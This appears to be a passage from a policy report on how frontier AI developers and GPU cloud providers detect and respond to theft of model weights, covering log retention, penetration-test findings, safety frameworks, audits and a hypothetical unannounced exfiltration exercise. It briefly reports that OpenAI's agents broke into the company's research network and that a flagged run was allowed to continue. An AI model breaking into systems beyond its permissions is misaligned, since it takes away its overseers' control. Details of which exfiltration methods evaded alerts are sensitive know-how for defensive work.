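The other victims had trouble working out what the group had taken. Microsoft switched on the premium log for Commerce, but it recorded only new activity because Microsoft had never collected the older data. Microsoft first dated the access to June 21, but audit logs later showed access from June 6. The campaign may also have begun before its published start date of May 15, because that date reflects a standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because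 Microsoft's initial advice suggested a theory that proved wrong.

Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the group stole the key. In September 2023, it published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but took six months to correct the statement. A developer whose provider is breached should therefore ask for the records that support the provider's explanation.

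The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers' own staff, and give customers the logs at no extra charge. It recommended keeping these logs for at least six months by default, and keeping logs for systems that hold master keys for as long as the key is in use plus at least two years.

This is only one case, and it involved email. A developer that rents bare metal runs more of its own software than a user of Exchange Online, so it can log more itself. But it depends just as much on its provider for the layers beneath that software.

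### A checkpoint that may have left through the provider's network

Suppose that on June 1 a developer finds a suspicious entry in its logs. On April 17, an account copied a two-terabyte checkpoint to another server in a rented cluster. The developer's own records end there, and it returned that server to the provider in May. To find out whether the checkpoint left the building, it needs these records:

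| Record | Who holds it | What it would show | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and login logs | Developer | Which program and account made the copy | Nothing, if the developer stores them outside the cluster |
| Storage access log | Whoever runs the storage | Whether the account read the whole file | Logging by default, with a live copy for the developer |
| Outbound traffic records | Provider | How much data left, when and to which address | At least six months' retention, in a form that separates tenants |
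| Address assignments | Provider | Which server was using the outbound address | The same retention |
| Management controller log | Provider | Whether someone restarted or reinstalled the server | A copy on request |
| Provider staff access log | Provider | Whether one of the provider's employees got onto the server | Coverage of all staff and subcontractors |
| Door records and camera footage | Provider or landlord | Whether someone carried out a drive | The same duties for the landlord |

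Neither CoreWeave's guide nor Crusoe's gives a retention period for any of these. The periods that are public are usually short. Microsoft's standard was 30 days, and the federal agency that CISA's red team attacked kept its logs for 60 to 90 days. If the provider deletes outbound traffic records after 30 days, the records were gone by May 17, two weeks before the developer knew to ask for them. If the provider keeps them for 90 days, the developer has until July 16 to ask.

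Providers often save space by recording only a sample of their traffic, but that would do little harm to this investigation. A two-terabyte file travels in about 1.3 billion packets of 1,500 bytes, so a router that records one packet in 1,000 would still have about 1.3 million entries from the theft. A year of sampled records would therefore be much more useful here than a month of complete ones.

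Evidence on a returned server is harder to preserve. A careful provider wipes the machine before the next tenant gets it, which protects that tenant but destroys the evidence. The contract could require the provider to save an image of the disk first, but that image might contain the model weights. The developer would do better to send host logs to its own servers throughout the rental, so that it loses little when the provider wipes the machine.

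The contract also has to specify how the developer gets the records. Commerce asked Microsoft for its internal logs and received only part of what it needed. A neocloud might refuse because its traffic records mix several customers' data, or its lawyers might want a week to review the request. The developer needs the right to get its own records within hours, without a court order, and to have the provider stop deleting them as soon as anyone suspects a theft.

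The thief could also be one of the provider's employees. In that case, records the provider hands over weeks later are less reliable than copies the developer received as the events happened.

### What providers tell the public

As a listed company, CoreWeave has to describe its cybersecurity in its annual filing. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists documented incident response plans, regular penetration tests, cyber insurance and outside forensic firms "retained for breach investigation and remediation support". The company also has teams for detection and response and for monitoring insider threats. The report doesn't name the forensic firms, mention any exercises, or give a detection time or a retention period.

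Much of the text, including "layered defense approach" and "continuous monitoring", would fit any large technology company. It also lists "detection and response" twice among the security staff's tasks, so it may not have been reviewed carefully. The most useful detail is that CoreWeave has forensic firms on retainer, because many companies arrange such help only after a breach. CoreWeave also requires the companies that own its data centre buildings to comply with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common security standards. That is reasonable, but an audit against either standard doesn't test whether guards would notice a missing drive.

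CoreWeave writes that no cybersecurity incident has materially affected its strategy, results or financial condition. This doesn't rule out smaller incidents or ones it didn't detect. There could also have been an incident that was serious for a customer but not for CoreWeave. If someone stole a customer's model weights through CoreWeave's network and the customer kept paying, the effect on CoreWeave's results might be small.

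CoreWeave's chief information security officer briefs the full board once a year, with updates as needed. In 2025, the company went from 32 data centres to 43 and more than doubled its active power, so a yearly briefing can go out of date quickly.

Nebius advertises six ISO cybersecurity certifications, a SOC 2 report, and the lowest level of a Cloud Security Alliance scheme. It also lists NIS2 and DORA, but these are EU laws, so it is hard to tell what Nebius has passed. None of these measures how fast its staff respond to incidents.

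CoreWeave offers its audit reports to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and a developer that spends billions can presumably ask for much more. But no neocloud appears to have published the results of a theft exercise, an unannounced red-team test or a real investigation.

Filings would probably not have exposed Microsoft's weaknesses in 2023 either. The public knows about them because a government panel interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, and published what it found. There seems to be no comparable investigation of a neocloud.

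### What testers found inside neoclouds

The main independent ratings come from SemiAnalysis, whose ClusterMAX 2.0 reviewed 84 providers. It has ten categories, including security, storage, networking and reliability, so a provider could earn a good overall rating with mediocre security. CoreWeave, the only provider with the top rating, highlights its penetration testing, threat detection and separation of tenants' networks on a marketing page, *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*.

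For the next edition, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Nanos and colleagues describe what went wrong, usually without naming the provider. Their testers used only flaws that were already public, some more than three years old.

- **Monitoring:** one provider gave the testers a dashboard whose access key could read every tenant's logs and performance data. The tenants included banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.
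- **Network:** on one cluster, the testers could list 532 machine names and connections, many belonging to other customers. On another, a single key held by the provider opened every server with full administrator rights.
- **Control plane:** one provider shared its control plane between tenants and ran software more than two years out of date. The testers used one account to run commands in a second account that they also owned. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months.
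- **Network cards:** some servers have network cards with their own small computer, which keeps its software when the provider wipes the server. On at least one machine, a tenant could reach that computer and potentially leave something behind for the next tenant.

The monitoring flaw is particularly bad for incident response because a thief who can read the provider's logs can see which projects are running and where, and may be able to tell whether anyone has noticed the theft.

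Only a few of the providers automatically tracked newly published flaws. Most of the others updated their software monthly or less often, which gives attackers weeks to exploit a published flaw.

Nanos and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 providers had each flaw. SemiAnalysis also sells research on the industry, so it benefits from dramatic articles. But the providers supplied the clusters for testing and had a strong incentive to provide their best, so ordinary customers may get worse clusters. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften an earlier finding, which is a reason to be wary of what providers write about themselves.

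The tests also measured how well providers separate their tenants, and only incidentally whether they detect intruders. In the examples Nanos and colleagues describe, the testers told the provider about the problem, and no provider is reported to have noticed the probing first. This is weak evidence of poor detection, because staff who knew about the tests may have ignored alerts.

Sharing hardware carries some risk even when the provider configures everything correctly. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which one tenant could reconstruct another's private prompts from traces in shared memory. Chips that encrypt data while they use it reduce this risk but are somewhat slower and less flexible. Models are more exposed to such attacks when they are serving customers than when they are being trained. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that training usually runs on uniform, tightly controlled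 clusters, while developers spread the finished model over rented chips and shared data centres.

### Are specialised providers weaker than large clouds?

Neoclouds have grown fast. CoreWeave had 10 data centres at the end of 2023 and 43 two years later, while its revenue grew from $229 million to $5.1 billion. A security team that has to cover several new sites a year has less time to learn what normal traffic looks like at each. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders to report security flaws, whereas Microsoft and Google offer six-figure rewards.

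Large clouds have also had longer to learn from attacks, though that experience seems to help only if they act on it. After a group linked to the Exchange Online hackers broke into Google in 2009, Google rebuilt its login systems so it could check whether it had issued a given pass. Microsoft had the same warning, but the Board found that it lacked protections that other large providers had adopted.

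The argument for neoclouds is that they have less to defend. Their largest deals often commit a whole site to a single customer, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. A developer that is the only customer at a site has little exposure to most of the flaws that SemiAnalysis found, and unfamiliar traffic should be easier to notice there. Large clouds run many connected services, and the connections can create weaknesses. The stolen Microsoft key should have opened only consumer accounts, but it also opened business accounts because of a flaw Microsoft had introduced while combining parts of its consumer and business login systems.

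Large clouds also make ordinary mistakes. Microsoft's Azure passed several of SemiAnalysis's software checks, but it ran an outdated NVIDIA driver in both environments tested. An unnamed, low-rated neocloud failed all four checks in one comparison. Neoclouds probably differ more from one another than the best of them differ from a large cloud.

The infrastructure a developer rents may therefore matter more than the type of provider. A whole bare-metal site at a well-run neocloud is probably safer from other tenants than a few shared machines at a large cloud, but no safer from the provider's own administrators. Neither arrangement is likely to stop the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand attacks from such states.

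Large clouds may have an advantage in investigating a theft, because they have sold detailed logging for years and the Board pressed them to make it standard. It is unknown whether neoclouds keep comparable records. A developer can find out by sending a two-terabyte dummy file out of a rented cluster without warning the provider's on-call staff. If nobody from the provider calls, the developer could wait 60 days and then ask how much data left the cluster on the day of the test and where it went.

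## What do developers disclose about their readiness, and what does the law require?

Frontier developers, like the neoclouds, describe their plans for handling a breach but publish almost no results. Most of these plans are in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All except the one from Naver, a South Korean company, covered the security of model weights. But METR defines weight security as measures that prevent unauthorised access, so a framework can cover it without mentioning detection or response.

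### What the frameworks commit to

Google DeepMind's framework recommends a RAND security level, from SL2 to SL4, for each dangerous capability. It calls for "security controls and detections" roughly in line with that level. Its only standard for detection is therefore RAND's benchmarks, which set no deadline for noticing a theft. The company describes the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do. Google separately tells its cloud customers how it handles incidents that affect their data.

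OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "appropriate security controls" during the development of any model that reaches its High capability threshold. Its list of controls includes continuous monitoring of logs, staff on call at all hours and independent audits, with findings "summarized publicly". The list doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop. It is also weak evidence of readiness, since OpenAI had people on call on June 27 and they still let the ExploitGym run continue.

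In its framework, Meta promises to protect its riskiest models against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Almost any level of security could satisfy that. xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize", but its framework also includes the unusually specific claim that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. The claim does not cover state actors. A good commercial red team could test it, but xAI has published no such test.

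None of the twelve frameworks comes from a Chinese developer. Z.ai, which made the model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, was one of the 16 companies that agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework. Anyone can download the weights of many Z.ai models, so nobody needs to steal those, but a thief could still want an unreleased checkpoint or the training methods. The lack of a framework shows that Z.ai has disclosed little, but it may still have a capable response team.

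The table summarises the frameworks, a plan that Anthropic published in 2024, and the company statements described in earlier sections. A developer may do much more than it publishes.

| Developer | Detecting theft | Response plan | Exercises | Outside testing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central logs, alerts on access to weights, decoys | Playbooks for investigating alerts | Not described | Outside red teams | Accounts of real incidents |
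| Google DeepMind | "Detections" in line with SL2 to SL4 | Not described for weights | Not described | Not described | None |
| OpenAI | Continuous monitoring of logs | Staff on call at all hours, new escalation rules since July | Discussions of "potential scenarios" | Independent audits | Accounts of real incidents |
| Meta | Not described | Not described for weights | Not described | Not described | None |
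| xAI | Not described | Steps for an imminent catastrophe, such as shutting a system down | Not described | Not described | None |
| Z.ai | No framework | No framework | No framework | No framework | None |

### Anthropic's plan and its later revisions

Anthropic has given the most detail. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of security measures, which remains in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to collect its main security logs in one place, investigate alerts using written playbooks, and track each incident in a casebook. It also planned to build automated alerts for access to critical assets such as model weights, and to plant fake weights as decoys. Outside red teams would imitate dishonest insiders and compromised suppliers.

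Of the four steps from a log entry to a severed connection, the list covers logging and alerts well. The playbooks should help with escalation, but nothing in the list establishes who may cut a connection or how quickly they should do it. Anthropic also wrote that many of the measures were already in place, but didn't say which. The ten notable measures in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) don't include decoys. Anthropic may have dropped the idea, or it may have installed decoys and chosen not to disclose them.

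The same log shows that Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting weights. The standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but on May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It brought the standard into force the same month (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard would probably still cover Linwei Ding, whose theft from Google a judge called feeble. It might not cover an engineer who administers checkpoint storage, although that engineer would be one of the hardest thieves to notice. Anthropic deserves some credit for logging the change, since readers could easily have missed it otherwise.

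In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading of the new text, identifies flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, has separate rules for redacting these reports and for outside review of them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, can request such a review and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer could ask for detection times if the terms of the review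 allow it.

### What auditors check for a certificate

Anthropic and OpenAI also advertise a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, which business customers often require. Both involve incident response. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company must monitor its systems for anomalies, decide which events are incidents and follow a defined response programme. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months.

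The controls in ISO 27001 include planning for incidents, assessing events, responding to incidents, learning from them and collecting evidence. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

Both are limited because auditors work from the incidents the company knows about. Suppose a developer opened 400 incident tickets last year and the auditor picks 25. Each has a severity rating, a named responder and a closing note, so the auditor finds no fault. But in March, a state-backed group copied a checkpoint without setting off an alert. The theft has no ticket, so the auditor would miss it even after reading all 400.

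Auditors also largely test a company against its own description of its controls. A developer whose procedure is to review alerts within one working day can pass by doing so, although a fast theft could be over by then. The company chooses which systems the audit covers, so a report on the business version of a chatbot may leave out the research clusters. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's research network.

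A clean Type 2 report is still useful, because it means the developer probably has a response plan and follows it at least sometimes. But the auditors don't imitate an attacker, so their report can't show whether anyone would notice an attack.

### Warnings to investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and amended the filing on November 2. Such a filing must list the risks to the business. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, 4.5 times as many as in Meta's filing. Anthropic lists the risk that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026). It also describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft (Zhou, *The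 China Clause*, 2026).

The warning about weights is surely correct, but it would be correct whether the developer could stop a theft in ten minutes or would need ten months to notice it. A statement of capability, however, can turn out to be false. For example, a company might write that in its last three unannounced tests, staff cut the connection within 40 minutes of the first outbound data, and an investor could ask to see the records.

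Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because an investor who loses money after a theft will find it harder to argue that the company never disclosed the risk. The long list of risks in Anthropic's S-1 is therefore not evidence that the company is badly prepared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he thinks a few parts deserve close attention.

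A company can also face legal penalties for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In October 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the technology company Unisys with doing this when it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data. Unisys paid a $4 million penalty. Anthropic would therefore run a legal risk if it knew that its model weights had been stolen and warned only that a theft might occur. The warning is slight evidence that Anthropic knows of no such theft, but it is no evidence about whether a theft went undetected.

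The cover of Anthropic's *S-1/A-1* carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, so investors can't assume that a regulator has verified its disclosures. The rules for a first share sale don't require a company to describe how it manages cybersecurity risks, but Anthropic will have to do so in its annual reports once it is listed. CoreWeave's annual report already includes such a description, which suggests that Anthropic's may be fairly general.

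### What the laws require

Until recently, developers made nearly all these disclosures voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes most risk management as voluntary, but notes that a few jurisdictions are beginning to require some practices by law. Three of these laws affect readiness.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how it identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents". Anthropic endorsed the law and praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they comply. According to its list of voluntary commitments, Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 that describes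 how it protects weights.

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state quietly copied a model and used it for research, the theft would probably not meet that test, so a developer could comply with the duty on incidents without planning for the most likely kind of theft. In a June 2026 proposal for a law on advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) suggested counting any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. That seems a clear improvement, because developers have to start responding long before anyone knows what the thief will do with the model.

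New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it will require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of model weights. It adds a state office to oversee these developers.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must decide which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also calls for red-teaming, intrusion-detection software, and a security team to handle its alerts. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and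 Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

| Law | Duty to prepare | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework on securing weights and responding to critical incidents | The attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Largely the same | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
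| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Adequate cybersecurity, with detection and response measures in the code | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Office is the regulator best placed to check on developers. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have to give it their frameworks, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand further information and impose fines. In California, no agency routinely inspects a developer's security. The attorney general would probably learn from a whistleblower, or after a security breach, that a developer had broken its framework.

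The Californian fine is also small. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force the developer to hand over internal records, and these consequences may worry it more than the fine.

Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to be vague about the very figures that would show whether they could stop a theft. A company that promises to investigate every alert about its weights within 30 minutes breaks that promise the first time somebody takes 45, but it could hardly ever break a promise to respond "appropriately". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A legislature could reduce this vagueness by requiring developers to file specific figures confidentially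 with a regulator, such as the dates of their last unannounced tests and the time each took to stop. None of the three laws appears to require this, or to set a deadline for detecting a theft or a minimum period for keeping security logs.

### What the ratings measure

The December 2025 evaluation of the twelve frameworks is the most detailed rating of what developers promise. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and quotations for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

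Information security falls under risk treatment, where the median score was 21%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The evaluation found that companies often attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to important actions. It also found that companies often leave unclear who makes the final decision, and unclear authority slows the response to a theft.

The researchers acknowledge that they graded the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A developer that publishes an excellent response plan but has never tested it would score higher than one that publishes nothing but has caught its last six red teams within an hour, even though the second would be much harder to steal from. The scores also cover risk management as a whole, so a company can gain several points by appointing a risk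 officer without changing how it monitors its weights.

Two other ratings cover more than the frameworks: the site AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The SaferAI researchers describe the index as having 33 indicators in six domains. In its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies, including three from China, and gave none higher than a C+. The panel used public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and didn't test the companies' defences. Because each grade covers so many subjects, a company with a C+ could have either a very good or a very bad response team.

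Disclosure may still be weakly related to readiness. A company that has thought hard about theft will find it easier to write a specific plan, and once the plan is published, employees can object if it isn't true. But security staff at a well-prepared company may argue most strongly for publishing less.

### Why developers publish so little

Developers' main reason for withholding details is that disclosure would help attackers. When Anthropic published its list in 2024, it said it had balanced transparency against "the imperative to protect sensitive security details". This reasoning is plainly right for many details. A thief who knew the threshold of the outbound alarm would stay just below it, and one who knew which checkpoints were fake would avoid them. Even an accurate average response time can help an attacker if it reveals that responses are slow on Sundays.

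The argument is much weaker for other facts. A thief gains very little from learning that a developer held an exercise on stolen weights in September, that an outside red team attacked without warning in the spring, or that the company keeps its network logs for two years. Some disclosures might even deter theft. An intruder who has read that there are fake weights in the system has to wonder whether each file is real. Anthropic evidently thought it could mention decoys safely.

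The timing of publication also matters. If a test shows that analysts ignored an alarm for six hours, publishing that result the next day would be reckless. Publishing it a year later, after the developer has fixed the problem and a second test has confirmed the fix, would reveal a weakness that no longer exists. CISA publishes its red-team findings without naming the organisations. Anonymity is harder for frontier developers because there are so few that readers could often guess which one was tested.

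Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, lawsuits and awkward questions from customers, and outsiders can't tell why a particular company is withholding information. A private audit could cover the details that are too dangerous to publish. A developer that refuses both to publish and to allow a private audit can't justify refusing the audit by the need to keep secrets from thieves.

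## How could an outside assessor judge one developer's readiness?

An assessor with private access should trust evidence more when the developer had less chance to choose or prepare it. The table ranks six kinds of evidence on that basis, strongest first.

| Evidence | Access the assessor needs | How an unprepared developer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Permission to attack live systems, and one or two insiders who can keep a secret | The testers imitate a thief who is easier to catch than the real one |
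| Record of a real incident | The original alerts, messages and logs as well as the final report | Staff caught one clumsy intruder and missed a better one |
| Log samples | Logs for machines and dates that the assessor picks | The logs are complete, but nobody reads them |
| Exercise records | After-action reports and proof of each fix | Staff handled an alert that the real software would never have raised |
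| Staff interviews | Private conversations with people from every shift | Managers offer their best people, who describe how things should work |
| Written policy | The documents | Nobody follows it |

An assessor who runs tests knows about every attempted intrusion and can count how many the developer missed, whereas the developer's incident records cover only the intrusions it found. Those records do involve real intruders, which is arguably a reason to rank them above tests. They are most useful when they show a failure. OpenAI's record for June 27, for example, shows that staff investigated a correct alert and let the run continue.

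Policies and interviews are better at exposing problems than at ruling them out. If three analysts, asked separately, name different people as having the authority to disconnect the training cluster, the developer has a problem regardless of its written policy. Matching answers are weaker evidence of readiness, because the analysts may simply have read the policy.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that outside experts with deep access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The proposal covers four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, social harms such as emotional dependence, and information security, which includes theft of model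 weights.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in their conclusions. A high level doesn't mean the developer is secure, since an auditor could be very confident that its security is poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model through an interface, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
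| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, sample logs, escalation records, past incidents, staff from several teams | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

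In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought the two highest levels might become practical in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers.

An AAL-1 audit would show almost nothing about theft, because the auditor examines one AI system and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. The paper warns about this kind of mistake, where an audit covers a developer's well-protected public service and misses exposed training clusters and weight storage. AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor could read how staff handled past alerts. The paper suggests reviewing incident response in depth once or twice a year, since it changes more slowly than the models.

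Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, which seems too late to start testing whether staff would notice a theft. A developer could add unannounced theft tests to an AAL-2 audit now. The levels mainly reflect how well an auditor could detect lies by a company, and ruling out lies requires technology that doesn't exist yet. But a developer that wants to know how its staff would do has no reason to cheat. CISA's red teams have for years attacked willing organisations without warning their defenders, and Brundage and colleagues themselves want active attacks to be a core part of security audits.

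### Which audits have taken place?

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic has since given METR access that goes well beyond AAL-1. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. The team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

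Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the work as evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. None of these tasks would show whether anyone monitors the storage servers.

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with a White House task force to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. The pledge adds dates to a September accord, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises for not defining who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope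 for a broad endorsement. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about scope, and SOC 2 reports have the same limitation.

No frontier developer appears to have published an audit that tested whether its staff would notice someone copying the model weights. METR's October tests of OpenAI's monitoring came fairly close, but those monitors look for misbehaving AI agents rather than thieves. AVERI may eventually help. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute's plans for pilot audits, though AVERI doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

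### An assessment of an invented developer

Suppose a developer trains its models on one cluster that it rents from a neocloud. Each checkpoint is two terabytes, and the developer caps outbound traffic at 400 megabits per second, so a thief would need about 11 hours to copy one. The developer has a clean SOC 2 report, and its staff did well in a tabletop exercise in the spring. Its policy requires analysts to escalate any alert about model weights within 30 minutes.

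The board hires an assessor for eight weeks. Only the head of security and one manager at the neocloud know when the tests will happen.

**Telemetry.** The assessor picks 50 random combinations of machine and date from the past 180 days and asks for the login, storage and outbound traffic records for each. The developer produces all 50 login records and all 50 storage records. If more than about 6% of either type were missing, a sample that size would probably have included a gap. But the neocloud can supply only 26 of the 50 outbound traffic records, because it has deleted the other 24, which were all more than 90 days old.

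A red team makes ten unannounced attempts to copy a dummy checkpoint out of the cluster. In these tests, "full speed" means 400 megabits per second.

| Test | Start | Method | Time to alert | Time to escalate | Time to contain | Share copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Full speed | 8 min | 20 min | 12 min | 6% |
| 2 | Thursday, 3 p.m. | Full speed | 8 min | 35 min | 17 min | 9% |
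| 3 | Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Half speed | 25 min | 40 min | 15 min | 6% |
| 4 | Tuesday, 2 a.m. | Full speed | 9 min | 95 min | 36 min | 21% |
| 5 | Saturday, 1 p.m. | Full speed | 10 min | 225 min | 25 min | 39% |
| 6 | Sunday, 4 a.m. | Full speed | 8 min | 410 min | 42 min | 69% |
| 7 | Saturday, 9 p.m. | Half speed | 22 min | Never, an analyst closed the alert | Never | 100% |
| 8 | Over 20 days | 100 gigabytes a day | No alert, but an engineer noticed after 9 days | Same day | Same day | 45% |
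| 9 | Over 20 days | 100 gigabytes a day | Never | Never | Never | 100% |
| 10 | Monday, noon | Through the neocloud's management network | Never | Never | Never | 100% |

The software raised an alert in seven tests and an engineer noticed an eighth theft, so the developer could truthfully report that it detected eight out of ten. It stopped seven before the whole file was copied. RAND suggests assuming that a tenth of the file is enough for a thief. On that assumption, the developer prevented a serious loss in only three tests.

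Analysts took 20 to 40 minutes to escalate an alert during working hours, and between 95 minutes and nearly seven hours at night or on weekends. They met the 30-minute limit for one of the seven alerts. The software raised each of these alerts quickly, so faster alerts would have made little difference in these tests.

**Reconstruction.** In the first week, the assessor also secretly staged a theft. A contractor's account copied a whole dummy checkpoint and sent 1.3 terabytes of it to one outside address and the remaining 0.7 terabytes to another. Five weeks later, the assessor gives the security team the first address and 48 hours to work out what happened. The team correctly identifies the file and the account within five hours. But it wrongly reports that only 1.3 terabytes left and that the thief's copy is incomplete, because the second transfer appears only in the neocloud's traffic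 records, which arrive six days later.

That wrong answer is worse than no answer, because the developer might have told the government that the thief didn't have a working model. The team should have said that it couldn't yet measure the loss.

The developer is prepared to respond to a hurried theft on a weekday, but to very little else. Its written policy, SOC 2 report and exercise would each have suggested that it was prepared for a wider range of incidents.

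The easiest improvement is to let the analyst on duty block outbound traffic without approval. If escalation had just met the 30-minute limit in tests 4 to 6, the red team would have got 10% to 12% of the file instead of 21% to 69%. Halving the outbound cap as well would reduce that to 5% or 6%. Neither change would catch the slow thefts, so the developer also needs an alarm for accounts that open a checkpoint without a reason. It also has to renegotiate its contract with the neocloud so that it gets traffic records immediately, can keep them for longer, and receives alerts from the management network. The assessor should then repeat the tests with a different red team.

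### How little a few tests prove

Suppose a developer runs three tests and detects all three. A developer with a true detection rate of 37% would do this about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 37%. In general, after *n* tests without a miss, this lower bound is the *n*th root of 0.05.

| Tests, all detected | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
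| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A developer that detects ten out of ten thefts could still have a true detection rate of only 75%. The hypothetical developer, which detected eight out of ten, could have a true rate as low as 49%.

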